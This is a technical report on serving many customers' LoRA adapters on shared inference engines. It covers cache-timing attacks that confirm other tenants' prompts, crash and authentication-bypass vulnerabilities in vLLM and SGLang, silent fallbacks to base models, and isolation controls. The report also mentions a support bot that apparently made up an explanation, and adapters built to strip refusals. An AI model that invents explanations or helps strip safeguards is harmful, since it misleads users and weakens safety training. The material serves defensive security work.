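Delaying replies hides cache hits less well than it first appears to. If the provider delays only the reply that hit the cache, the requests behind it still finish early, and Sun and Xiao detected the hit from their timing with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Adding random noise of about 20 milliseconds to every reply barely affected the test for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on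 how much time the hit had saved.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays replies more selectively. Someone who reconstructs a secret has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts these continuations and, once they exceed a limit, delays replies on that opening so that hits look like misses. In tests on three models, it cut the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of random guessing. The isolation-style defences that Yan and Zhang compared it with raised the median wait for harmless requests by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load.

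Mirage is a weaker defence against an attacker who needs only one guess, because it deliberately lets the first few guesses through without delay. It also lets the GPU start the next request sooner when a hit saves work. This improves speed, but requests behind the hit should then finish early, which is what Sun and Xiao's method detects. They did not test Mirage, so this weakness is an inference.

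Sun and Xiao also prove that no way of disguising the timing can avoid the trade-off entirely. If a tenant gets faster replies because others have sent the same text, the speed is itself evidence that they sent it. Suppose the provider limits any attacker's advantage to ε, k other tenants have sent a text, and latency can vary over a range R. Sharing the text can then improve a tenant's average latency by at most

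R × k × ε.

With latency capped at one second, one other sender, and ε = 0.01, the average gain is at most 10 milliseconds. If ε is zero, tenants gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider benefits, through idle GPU time.

Even that benefit has a drawback, because the provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken and has to pause long enough to cover the uncertainty. In one illustration with a full queue, the pauses used up the saving from a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds. Sun and Xiao therefore advise providers that need isolation to use a different salt for each group that trusts its members, and to treat any wider sharing as a deliberate leak.

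### Same adapter, another adapter or no adapter

The timing measurements above used models without adapters, so their implications for adapters are inferred from the cache key. Because vLLM's key includes the adapter's ID, a guessed prompt can produce a cache hit only on text that someone else sent to the same adapter.

If a provider offers one billing adapter to many customers, those customers can test each other's prompts unless they have different salts. So can customers who use the plain base model, because their requests all leave the adapter field empty. On a service where most customers never upload an adapter, base-model users may be the largest exposed group.

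A tenant with a private adapter is better protected because the adapter's ID works much like a salt, but only if the service checks who may call each adapter. Otherwise, any customer who names the billing adapter in a request can test for prompts that others have sent to it.

The protection has exceptions. Activated adapters deliberately share state with the base model until their trigger appears, so a tenant on the base model could test guesses about the first part of a prompt sent to one of these adapters. A shared cache tier that leaves the adapter out of its key removes the protection altogether. Tenants on all adapters also share a queue, so any of them can notice that the server is busy, although this doesn't reveal anyone's text.

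### Does a loading delay show that an adapter is in use?

In principle, the delay while an adapter loads could also reveal something about which adapters other tenants have been using. This is an inference from how engines load and evict adapters, not a demonstrated attack.

The simplest case is an adapter that several customers can call. If it has been idle for long on a busy server, it has probably lost its slot, and the next request to it will be slow. A fast reply therefore suggests that another customer used it recently.

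A tenant could also use its own private adapter to estimate how many others had been active since its last request, though not whose they were. vLLM evicts the least recently used adapter regardless of who owns it, so on a server with eight places, a tenant's adapter loses its place only after requests have used at least eight others. The tenant could infer the eviction from a slow reply. A tenant that filled most of the places with its own adapters could detect a smaller number of outside ones.

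Whether anyone could measure this delay depends on where the adapter is loaded from. Copying it from ordinary memory to the GPU is so quick that the delay would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in latency. Loading from disk or a storage bucket takes longer. In the vLLM forum thread *LoRA requests are causing generate to be extremely slow*, the first of four prompts took about 108 seconds, and the other three finished within the next five. A reply attributes the slow start to loading and preparing the adapter. But the user was running custom code and still looking for the bottleneck, so 108 seconds is not a typical loading time.

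Pinning an adapter to its slot or merging it into a copy of the model on a dedicated deployment would remove this signal.

### What a wrong reply can disclose

A timing test can only confirm text that the attacker has already guessed, but if an adapter has memorised some of its training data, a misrouted reply could disclose that text without any guessing.

Adapters are often trained on private data. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a production service whose models are fine-tuned on customer data and subject to rules about where that data may go. Suppose a law firm's adapter had memorised a settlement clause that names a client. If the server misrouted another company's request for a settlement draft to that adapter, the reply might include the clause and the client's name.

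This example is hypothetical, and it depends on a prompt that happens to bring out the memorised text. Most misrouted prompts would concern the sender's own business, so they would be more likely to expose the other tenant's product names, document formats or way of labelling data than a complete record. The sender's information could also leak to the other tenant. If the service keeps a separate log for each adapter and shows it to the adapter's owner, a misrouted prompt would appear in the wrong customer's log.

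Content can also cross between requests even when each request gets the correct adapter. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that sends many overlapping, valid requests to a server and looks for crashes, stalls and altered answers. In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model, GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the engines' developers confirmed 10 of them.

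Seven of the confirmed problems involved corrupted or poorly isolated state. In one example, a request reused another request's stale cached state, and its answer confidently gave a wrong value copied from that request. The prompts were synthetic, so no customer's data leaked. But part of one request's content appeared in another's answer, which is more direct evidence of a leak than a timing difference would be.

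Some methods of compressing adapters raise a different concern about private data. Instead of storing A and B for every tenant, a joint compression method looks for patterns that many adapters have in common. It approximates each adapter's change to a weight matrix as

ΔWᵢ ≈ U Sᵢ V,

where U and V are the same for all tenants and only the small matrix Sᵢ belongs to tenant i. U and V form the shared basis. The server saves memory because it stores them once, but it computes them from adapters that tenants trained on private data.

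Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pin Once, Swap Light* that sharing one basis across tenants' adapters may weaken the isolation of their data. They don't measure a leak, and it is unclear how much anyone could learn about one tenant from a basis built from hundreds of adapters. It is more certain that the operator has to recompute the basis when a tenant joins or leaves, which can change the approximation of every other tenant's adapter even though their training data hasn't changed.

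Their alternative splits each adapter into a shared part, which the provider trains only on public data, and a very small private part for each tenant. On the GSM8K maths test, rank-1 private parts scored 56.9%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary rank-16 adapters and 49.0% for adapters compressed into a shared basis. The shared part had been trained on GSM8K, which probably helped. The design keeps private data out of the shared part, but a tenant's private part could still memorise that data and reveal it in a misrouted reply.

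### How one tenant can slow down another

Mixing adapters in one batch adds little overhead when they have similar ranks, but Jaiswal and colleagues found that it can add substantial delay when the ranks differ. They served a rank-8 adapter and a rank-128 adapter from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For the rank-8 requests, the 95th percentile of the time to first token (the wait that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed) was 84% higher than on a server handling the same amount of purely rank-8 traffic.

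Part of the reason is that a larger adapter needs more arithmetic. On its own, a rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 one to process a 2,000-token prompt. The kernels that combine adapters in a batch also size their work for the highest rank present. Punica's kernel pads every request to that rank. S-LoRA's kernel avoids some of the padding, but the highest rank still determines its schedule and memory layout. A tenant with a small adapter therefore gets slower service when its requests are batched with those of a tenant with a larger one.

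The size of the effect depends on the hardware and the model. When Jaiswal and colleagues split the 7-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs, a rank-128 adapter running alone took only 20% longer to produce its first token than a rank-8 adapter. With a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the difference was up to 45%.

A tenant can cause this without intending harm, simply by choosing a high rank for better accuracy. An operator can lower the maximum rank or keep adapters of similar rank together. Jaiswal and colleagues' system, LoRAServe, groups adapters by rank across servers and moves them as demand changes. On production traces, it reduced the time to first token by up to a factor of nine and met the same latency targets with up to 50% fewer GPUs.

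A single tenant can cause far worse delays by triggering a bug. In vLLM, GRIEF found a valid combination of request settings that raised other users' time to first token 1,361-fold and then stopped their requests from progressing. The server stayed up and reported no error. Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to the central routine that drives every request, which repeatedly lost its turn to run.

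### When one request stops the whole server

Adapters can also bring down a shared server. GRIEF found that a mix of valid base-model and adapter requests could crash SGLang when memory for cached state was nearly full and adapter requests arrived in bursts. The scheduler's record of active adapters no longer matched the set that was loaded, and a check inside the engine detected the mismatch and ended the process. This stopped service for every tenant on the server, but without the check the engine might have continued with the wrong adapter. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs showed normal replies just before the failure.

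A 2024 bug in vLLM 0.4.2 caused one failed adapter load to break every request in progress. The engine loaded adapter files in the same operation that ran the model for the current batch, so a loading error, for example because the adapter's rank exceeded the server's limit, ended the whole operation. A tenant who could supply an adapter could therefore have disrupted the service with a misconfigured file.

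The bug has probably been fixed. The release notes for vLLM 0.7.0 list a change to "validate lora adapters to avoid crashing server", which fits the problem, but they don't link it to this bug. The current loading call also returns an error when an adapter can't be loaded.

Fixing adapter loading doesn't remove the risk to other tenants, because they all still share one engine process. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in vLLM versions from 0.12.0 up to, but not including, 0.24.0. With certain models, any user allowed to request a completion could shut down the server by sending the prompt as embeddings instead of text. The request didn't need an adapter, but on a multi-adapter server it would have cut off every tenant.

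## What has been observed in public services?

Customers of hosted fine-tuning services have publicly reported many faults, but none is a confirmed case of a wrong or missing adapter. The closest reports are from OpenAI customers who sent requests to a fine-tuned model and got answers that looked like the base model's. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it serves fine-tuned models, so adapters may not have been involved. A missing adapter would explain such answers, but so would a change in how the service presents the prompt to the model.

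The table grades the main items. In a provider's statement, the company acknowledges a fault. A reproducible report describes a test that others could repeat, and an unconfirmed complaint is a customer's account without such a test.

| Item | Did callers get an error? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Partial degradation" of fine-tuned models' outputs at OpenAI | Unknown | Provider's statement, title only |
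| Base-like first answer from a new GPT-4.1 fine-tune | No | Unconfirmed complaint |
| Trained behaviour much rarer in one OpenAI interface than in another | No | Reproducible report |
| Trained behaviour lost when a request included an image | No | Reproducible report |
| Garbled text from unchanged GPT-4o fine-tunes, December 2025 | Only some timeouts | Unconfirmed complaints from several customers |
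| Garbled text from an unchanged GPT-4.1 mini fine-tune | No | Unconfirmed complaint |
| "Model not found" for GPT-4.1 nano fine-tunes, November 2025 | Yes | Provider's statement of recovery; error counts from one customer |
| Chat titles and billing details shown to other ChatGPT users, March 2023 | No | Provider's statement |
| Claude answers that seemed to belong to other customers, June 2026 | Some did | Unconfirmed complaints |

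### A base-like first answer

The status entry with the most relevant title is OpenAI's *Partial degradation of finetuned models outputs*. Only the title is available, without a date, cause or description. The word "outputs" suggests that the models returned poor answers rather than errors, but those answers could have been garbled, similar to the base model's, or just less accurate.

In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *First API request after deploying a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model...*, Corentin reported that the first request to a newly deployed model often got a generic answer or broken JSON (a structured text format that programs can read). Every later request worked. Staff replied that they were looking into whether this was expected when a model starts up. In the meantime, they suggested sending a "warm-up" request and ignoring the answer.

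Another user tried to reproduce the fault with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano model that had been idle for months. The first reply took 6.9 seconds but had the brooding personality the user had trained, while the base model answered the same question with a cheerful offer of help. The user's earlier attempts could not have revealed the fault, because the base model would also have given the fine-tunes' correct answers. Staff then asked Corentin for the IDs of the training job and the first two requests. After getting no answer, they closed the thread without giving a cause.

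A service that answered with the base model while an adapter was still loading would produce the pattern Corentin described. The slow first reply in the other user's test fits a service that loads weights on demand, but that service evidently waited for the weights to load before answering. But one successful first call doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. If half of all first calls went wrong, a single test would miss the problem half the time.

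### The same model through two interfaces

Developers can send requests to OpenAI's models through an older interface, Chat Completions, or a newer one, Responses. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a post by AI safety researchers, describes a model they had fine-tuned to write ungrammatically. It made grammatical errors in almost 90% of its answers through Chat Completions and 10% through Responses. The researchers first thought the training had failed, because OpenAI's online test page had switched to Responses by default.

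They suspect that the two interfaces encode prompts differently. Chat Completions labels each piece of a message as text, while Responses distinguishes input text from output text. If the service turns those labels into different special tokens, a prompt in the new format might not trigger behaviour that a model learned from the old one, even with the adapter present and working as trained.

Two details favour this kind of explanation over a missing adapter. A capable base model rarely writes ungrammatically, so the errors that remained in 10% of answers suggest that the trained weights were still in use at least some of the time. A commenter also found that, on one prompt, GPT-4o mini without any fine-tuning always returned a bare rejection through Responses but gave detailed reasoning through Chat Completions. A missing adapter can't explain that difference, because the model had no adapter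 in the first place.

The researchers also compared models that they had trained to misbehave. They found no clear overall difference in misalignment between the two interfaces, but some prompts got different answers depending on which interface was used. A model trained to take risks showed this difference even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, and each interface gave the same answer on every attempt. If some replicas had lacked the adapter, repeated requests would probably have produced a mixture of answers. The cause matters less for safety testing, since a model could pass an evaluation through one interface and behave differently for customers who use the other.

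The forum thread *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior* describes a second dispute about the two interfaces. A developer had fine-tuned GPT-4o on images and text, and the model worked through Chat Completions but behaved like ordinary GPT-4o through Responses. The developer said OpenAI's support service had explained that Responses did not support fine-tuned models and used the base model's behaviour even when the request named a fine-tuned one.

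That would be a fail-open service by design, but the explanation was second-hand and at least partly wrong. Another user found that several text-only fine-tunes did show their trained behaviour through Responses, and suspected that a support bot had made up the explanation. The user then trained a new model on images, deliberately overfitting it to make its behaviour unmistakable. Given an image it hadn't seen in training, the model replied in its trained format through Chat Completions but not through Responses. An older GPT-4o fine-tune lost its personality through Responses as soon as a request included an image.

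Two people observed the loss, and one of them ran a controlled comparison. The tester concluded that images disabled the fine-tuned weights, but the thread also suggests that a changed prompt could be the cause. According to the tester, when a request includes an image, OpenAI inserts its own instructions before the customer's, including a ban on identifying real people. Those instructions weren't in the training examples, and a third user had found that narrowly trained models became indistinguishable from the base model whenever anything in the prompt changed. The tester suggested adding OpenAI's instructions to the customer's own prompt to see whether a closer match changed the result, but nobody posted the outcome.

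### Garbled answers from unchanged models

In *FIne-tuned GPT-4o Model Output Format Issues and Timeouts After Recent Service Outage*, a customer whose prompts and settings hadn't changed reported timeouts and malformed JSON. The number 22 kept appearing at random places in the output. Three other customers described similar problems, which one said began at 21:00 UTC on December 16, 2025. One posted a passage of a personal essay with numbers and the word "experimental" scattered through its sentences. The first customer reported that service was back to normal by 00:43 UTC on December 18. A missing adapter is a poor explanation for the garbled text, because the base model alone writes fluently.

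Four customers are unlikely to have made the same mistake at the same time, so OpenAI's service was probably at fault. Several mechanisms could produce such text, including corrupted weights, damaged cached state, and an adapter slot that still held part of an earlier adapter. The thread contains no evidence for one over the others, and nobody reported testing the base model at the same time. OpenAI's status page listed an incident on those dates, *Finetuning jobs are intermittently failing* (2025), but it concerned the jobs that train new models, not the answers of existing ones.

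In *Degraded Performance on gpt-4.1-mini ft*, a customer who had used the same fine-tuned model for a year at temperature 0 reported that about every six months, the output made no sense for a day. Inputs that had worked before now failed too. Some replies contained an empty list followed by blank lines up to the length limit.

In this case, there is some evidence against an adapter fault. Another customer, who used GPT-4.1 mini and didn't mention fine-tuning, had also begun to see endless brackets and blank lines, with errors every minute. Both customers had asked the service to return JSON in a set structure. A problem in the base model or in how OpenAI steers it towards valid JSON could therefore explain both reports.

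The first customer's software retried whenever a reply wasn't valid JSON, which caught most of the failures. This check could not catch what the customer called the worst case, valid JSON with the wrong contents. A reply from the wrong adapter could also pass the check if both adapters used the same format.

### Why loud failures are found sooner

In November 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models began returning errors. In *All GPT-4.1-nano Fine-Tuned Models Returning “Model Not Found” Since Today*, mani.doraisamy reported that models that had worked until that day no longer seemed to exist, although they still appeared in OpenAI's list of training jobs. Another customer posted daily counts for requests to such models through the Responses API.

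| Date | Requests | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17 | 108,000 | 107 | 0.1% |
| November 18 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 33% |
| November 19, when the customer posted | 73,000 | 57,000 | 78% |

Staff at first said the problem was not widespread. Customers in the thread found that the same models still responded through Chat Completions, and some switched to it. Staff later confirmed that the models had recovered and said they were looking into the root cause, but they had not given one by the time the thread closed.

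Failures that return an error, like this one, are easy to find because software can count them. Every affected customer sees the same code and message, so they can quickly establish that they have the same problem. When a workaround succeeds, the errors stop. If the service silently drops the adapter and answers from the base model, the customer's software receives an ordinary success code. To catch the problem, someone has to read the answer, know how the fine-tuned model would have replied, and suspect the service rather than the prompt or the training. If the 107 failures on November 17 had been fluent answers from the base model, the customer would have had to find them among 108,000 normal replies.

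Most of the faults with fine-tuned models on OpenAI's status page caused visible errors. On September 23 (the entry gives no year), newly created models returned "not found" errors because requests lacked permission to use them. OpenAI reproduced the fault and expected a fix to stop the errors by 9:30 that evening, less than six hours after the first affected model was created. In another, undated entry, OpenAI reported very high error rates only for fine-tuned GPT-4o mini models. In *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), customers reported that their requests to fine-tuned models began failing at about 20:50 UTC on February 19, while the base models worked normally.

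All these services failed closed. OpenAI's older entry, *Degradation in serving fine tuned models* (2022), attributes a fault on June 3, 2022 to a recent software release, which engineers reversed within about an hour of the first notice. The entry doesn't specify whether "degraded" meant errors, delays or worse answers, but it shows that a routine release can disrupt fine-tuned models in particular.

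### Other providers and crossed answers

Brief searches found no reports of a wrong or missing adapter at Microsoft's Azure, Google, Fireworks (a company that hosts open models) or Tinker (a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab). The searches did not cover Amazon's AWS or Together, another host of open models. Most of the reports found concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because it has a large public forum where customers compare problems.

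The complaints about Google's service describe other symptoms, which don't suggest that another adapter responded. In *Vertex Finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025), a customer reported that the 95th-percentile response time of a fine-tuned model had jumped from about 5 seconds to over 30 and stayed there for 11 days. In *Fine tuned model in Vertex AI studio and use Python*, GG-Araujo described a model that sometimes gave good answers and sometimes empty or incomplete ones.

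There is also no known confirmed case of one customer receiving another's adapter at any hosted service. Providers have mixed up customers' data in other ways. cside's *AI API security* (2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI on March 20, 2023, when a server change caused a surge of cancelled requests to a shared cache. A bug in the software connecting to the cache then returned some users' data to others. ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations and sometimes an opening message. About 1.2% of subscribers to the paid Plus plan may have had billing details exposed. OpenAI confirmed the cause. The bug affected stored account data and conversations rather than model weights.

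On June 5, 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported getting answers to other people's prompts. cside, which sells security monitoring for web browsers, considers the reports consistent with a leak between customers but not proof of one. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, Anthropic's incident report lists elevated errors on five models for a little over three hours and doesn't mention exposed data.

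An answer to somebody else's question is easy to notice. If reports of such answers can remain unconfirmed for months, a request sent to the wrong adapter could easily go unreported, because the customer still gets an answer to their own question.

### Why the record is so thin

Customers of a hosted service can't see which weights produced an answer. A reply usually includes a model name, but even a precise name would not prove that the right adapter was used. Zairi (2026), in *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, reported that Azure's Completions interface returned the underlying model and version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", while its Responses interface returned only the name the customer had chosen for the deployment, "gpt-5-01". The case didn't involve fine-tuning, but it shows that a reply may only repeat the customer's own name for a model.

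Providers can record more, including the adapter and time for each request. The production trace that Jaiswal and colleagues used to test their system lists both for 250,138 requests to five adapters over eight hours. But such a log normally records the adapter that the request selected, not the slot that the engine used.

Researchers outside the companies have even less data, because no known public trace of language-model requests identifies the adapter. Kliukovkin found two partial substitutes, neither of which could reveal a misrouted request. A public dataset from an image-generation service records how many adapters each request used, but not which ones. A trace of language-model serving released in 2026 records whether each running copy served a base model, a fine-tuned model or both, but it has no records of individual requests.

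Status pages can miss small faults too. OpenAI reports availability in aggregate across all customer tiers, models and error types, so a failure in one size of fine-tuned model barely changes the figure. Wrong answers don't affect availability if the service counts them as successes. In the November thread, the customer who posted the error counts asked OpenAI to monitor the quality of fine-tuned models' responses and add it to the status page.

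Customers also have little reason to keep investigating once a warm-up request, a retry or a switch to the other interface gets the product working again, so they stop collecting evidence. Corentin's thread ended because two request IDs were missing.

Finding a silent fault from outside can take a deliberate and expensive search. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published by the news site anoni.net, describes one such search involving OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies that run models. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with a unique web address and fake login credentials. When someone tried to use the credentials, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. By their account, at least three providers had suffered breaches.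 OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew a no-storage label from 125 endpoints. Without the planted addresses and credentials, the leaks might have stayed hidden. The method detects people reading stored prompts, but it does not detect wrong adapters.

New customers can no longer look for such faults in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Since May 7, 2026, OpenAI has refused new training jobs from organisations that had never run one, and in July it extended this to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will also lose the ability to train models. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the image test on a fine-tuned GPT-4o unless the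 company arranges dedicated capacity for them.

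## Which controls keep adapters and tenants apart?

An operator can place a control at each step of a request's path, from the gateway that receives the request to the log entry for the reply. Each control covers only its own step. For example, a gateway can stop a tenant from calling another tenant's adapter, but it can't catch a mix-up in the engine's slot table, which it has no access to.

| Step | Control | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves |
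|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Check that the caller may use the adapter | One tenant calls another's adapter | Mix-ups inside the engine |
| Name lookup | Match the name to one fixed version and its fingerprint | Old weights under a current name | A wrong entry in the lookup table |
| Loading | Compare the adapter with the base model and inspect its weights | Adapters that don't fit or do nothing | A sound adapter in the wrong slot |
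| Execution | Refuse the request if the adapter is missing | Fallback to the base model | Drops that raise no error |
| Cache lookup | Put the fingerprint and the tenant's salt in every cache key | Reuse of another adapter's or tenant's state | Delays from other tenants' load |
| Reply | Log the fingerprint of the weights in the slot | Misrouting that nobody can trace | The wrong answer itself, unless the engine compares fingerprints first |

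### Which adapters may a caller use?

vLLM can require an API key, but the key only admits a caller to the server. Red Hat's reference for the engine describes the option as a set of keys, any one of which will do. vLLM's *Security*, the developers' guide to protecting a server, describes no permissions for individual adapters. A tenant with a valid key can therefore presumably call any adapter on the server. Ray's users seem to be in the same position. Anyscale's *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs*, a guide from the company behind Ray, mentions no check on who is asking for an adapter.

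vLLM's lookup plugins might look like a natural place for such a check, since they run when a request names an adapter that isn't loaded. But in vLLM's example, the plugin receives only the names of the base model and the adapter, not the caller's identity. It also runs only for new names. Once it has loaded an adapter for one caller, the adapter is available to everyone else on the server.

The check therefore belongs in a gateway that can match each key to a tenant and to that tenant's list of permitted adapters. The list should treat the plain base model as one more adapter. If the billing tenant has no permission for the base model, a client bug that drops the adapter's name will produce an error at the gateway instead of a fluent answer from the base model.

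The gateway has to check every field that can select an adapter. In SGLang's native interface, adapter names are in the "lora_path" field, so a gateway that checks only "model" would miss them.

Two other request fields affect cached state. vLLM takes the cache salt from the request, so the gateway should replace the client's value with the tenant's secret. The developers recommend a long random value, such as 256 bits, because an attacker who can guess the salt can still run the timing test. vLLM also lets clients label an image or recording with an identifier so the server doesn't have to hash the file. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the server discards the later caller's image and uses the earlier one. A caller who deliberately copies another's identifier gets output based on the other caller's image.

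Three caches use these identifiers, but the salt separates entries only in the prefix cache. A gateway can keep tenants' entries apart in the other two by removing the identifiers or adding a secret prefix for each tenant.

### What do vLLM and SGLang leave to the operator?

vLLM's API key protects only addresses that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. vLLM lists others on the same server that need no key. One of them, /invocations, reaches the same functions as the protected addresses. Another, /update_weights, can replace the model's weights. The developers advise operators to put a reverse proxy (a server that screens incoming requests) in front of vLLM, let through only the addresses that customers need, and add authentication and logging there.

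Loading adapters at run time needs more protection than ordinary requests, because anyone who can load an adapter can change what a name refers to. The security guide warns that "Dynamic LoRA loading is not a secure operation" and advises operators to restrict the loading and unloading calls to trusted administrators. But vLLM protects these calls with the same API key as ordinary requests. If an operator enables runtime loading and gives tenants keys without putting a proxy in front of the server, any tenant could presumably unload another's adapter or load different weights under that adapter's name.

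According to SGLang's guide, loading or unloading an adapter requires a separate administrator's key. Without one, the server refuses the call, even if the caller has the ordinary key. An earlier version of the guide showed the same calls with no key at all, so older releases may lack this protection. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, the interface for loading adapters on a worker is off by default.

Listing adapters can also reveal one tenant's information to another. A request to vLLM's /v1/models endpoint returns the name of every adapter, and in vLLM's example the entry also includes the path to the adapter's files. The call requires a key, but the documentation doesn't describe any filtering by tenant. From a name such as "acme-merger-review", other customers would learn who uses the service and what for. The gateway should answer this call itself and return only the caller's own adapters.

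Operators shouldn't rely on the engine's key alone, as a 2026 flaw in vLLM shows. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, callers could use vLLM's API without the configured key in every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The cause was misplaced trust between Starlette, the web framework that vLLM uses, and the web server beneath it. The security company X41 found the flaw during a source code audit (GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746*, 2026).

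NixOS, a Linux project that tracks vulnerabilities in its packages, lists the bypass with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The score is based on the bypass having no effect on system integrity, but on a server with runtime loading enabled, an attacker could presumably also have used it to replace adapters. A proxy with its own authentication would probably have blocked the attack, if the engine could be reached only through that proxy.

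### Known flaws in adapter loading

The advisories found for adapter code concern attacks on the server, not misrouted requests. The most serious involves an SGLang call that loads an adapter directly from data in the request. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported on July 30, 2026 that an attacker with no credentials could use this call to run commands on the server. SGLang decoded the data with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, and the filter meant to block dangerous contents relied on an incomplete list. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) identifies versions up to 0.5.15 as affected.

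When CERT/CC published its report, no patch was available and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. It advised operators to block access to the server from untrusted networks, disable unused endpoints and turn off one of SGLang's pickle settings. The report also describes a flaw that could reveal API keys through the /server_info endpoint on servers where only the administrator's key was set. SGLang's adapter guide requires that key for runtime loading, so an operator who followed the guide and set no ordinary key could have been exposed.

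SGLang 0.5.10.post1 has a less serious flaw in the code that manages adapters. An attacker could send a crafted "lora_path" to trigger an internal check that should never fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity and difficult to exploit. VulDB's *vLLM up to 0.8.x OpenAI-compatible Serving Chat Endpoint vllm/lora/utils.py redos* describes text-matching patterns in vLLM, some of them in the adapter code, that crafted input could make extremely slow. This problem affected versions from 0.6.3 up to but not including 0.9.0.

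Adapters from tenants are untrusted files, so the operator should check their format before the engine reads them. Anyscale's guide requires a settings file and a weights file in safetensors format, which stores only numbers and their descriptions. Rejecting all other files would have kept pickled adapters out of storage, but it would not have protected SGLang's direct loading call.

### Fixed versions and fingerprints

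After the gateway approves a name, the service should match it to one fixed version of the adapter. For example, "billing" might point to version 3, and version 3 to a particular adapter fingerprint. To release new weights, the operator adds version 4 and moves the pointer to it. A conversation can stay on version 3 until it ends, and a replica that still holds version 3 can't serve it as version 4. To undo a bad release, the operator only has to move the pointer back.

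vLLM's own examples use looser identities. The one for in-place reloading puts the files from a folder called "v2" behind the unchanged name "my-adapter". Another example, a plugin that fetches adapters from a storage bucket, derives the integer ID from the adapter's name using Python's built-in hash function. New weights under the same name would get the same ID, and two workers could compute different IDs for the same adapter.

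The service should compute the fingerprint from the data it loads, because a version label only describes what the operator requested. The two can differ, as in CVE-2026-47155. Hugging Face keeps numbered revisions of each model, and an operator can pin vLLM to a revision the operator has reviewed. But vLLM did not apply the pin to every file, according to *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code, weights*, a copy of the advisory on the site of the security company Corgea.

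The clearest case was Kimi-Audio, which has a second network for processing sound. vLLM loaded the main weights from the pinned revision, but took the sound network's weights and settings from the repository's default version. A later change to those files could have changed the model's behaviour without changing the operator's configuration or any audit record based on it. Other affected parts included image processors and some program code.

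vLLM fixed the flaw in 0.22.0, the release that also fixed the API-key bypass. The advisory doesn't claim that anyone exploited it, and none of the listed files is a LoRA adapter. But an adapter's effect depends on the weights beneath it, so a complete fingerprint for a deployment has to cover the base model and the files that prepare its input, as well as A and B.

If a program hashes a file and the engine then reopens the same path, someone could replace the file in between. It is safer to read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and give the same bytes to the engine.

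### Checks when an adapter loads

vLLM's existing checks accept an adapter made for a different base model of the same shape. The engine does let an operator declare each adapter's base model at startup, but the guide describes this entry as mainly for display in the list of models. A real check would compare the fingerprint of the base weights on the server with that of the weights used in training. Comparing names isn't enough. Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* warns customers who download an adapter that its base may differ from the public weights on Hugging Face.

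Next, the loader should check that the engine applies every part of the adapter. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters has 28 layers, so an adapter that modifies seven matrices in each layer, with two adapter matrices for each, contains 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 matrices. If the engine matches only 112 of them to layers, the loader should refuse the adapter. This check would catch mismatched layer names, which can make an adapter load successfully but do nothing.

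The loader should also compare the rank and scaling factor with the values recorded at the end of training, and reject weights that are close to zero. No single threshold suits every adapter, as the borderline case in Aharon and colleagues' sample showed, but the operator can compare the size of BA with its value from training. The operator can then confirm the result by running the same prompt without randomness at different adapter scales. Setting the scale to zero should give exactly the base model's answer, and restoring it should change that answer.

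Some settings can only be checked by inspecting the adapter file. For mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks, vLLM can accept adapters in two file layouts. When both are in use, it relies on the caller to declare each file's layout. The developers warn that a wrong declaration will "silently produce garbage outputs, with no error at load time". The matrix names differ between the layouts, so an operator's own loader could use them to identify the right one.

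None of these checks can establish that an adapter is safe, because a malicious adapter built to remove refusals could have the right base model, layers, rank and size. The checks also don't prevent a later slot error.

### Refusing a request and recording what ran

If an approved adapter that carries safety training or a tenant's business rules is unavailable, the service should fail closed. If the operator allows a fallback to the base model, the service should label the reply with the model that produced it.

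Fallbacks can also happen when the operator sets up the service, as Fireworks AI documents for its own product. A customer who wants several adapters on one deployment has to choose a "shape", a tested combination of hardware and settings that Fireworks validates for exact versions of a base model. If the shape isn't valid for the customer's version, the service discards the choice without returning an error and uses a default setup that rejects this kind of adapter. According to Fireworks AI, the customer may then see an error when loading the adapter, or base-model behaviour "with no obvious cause".

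This is a provider's description of a silent drop, though not of a particular incident. Fireworks advises customers to check that a valid shape exists for their exact model version, not just for its family. The same mistake returns an error in training jobs, so failing closed is evidently possible.

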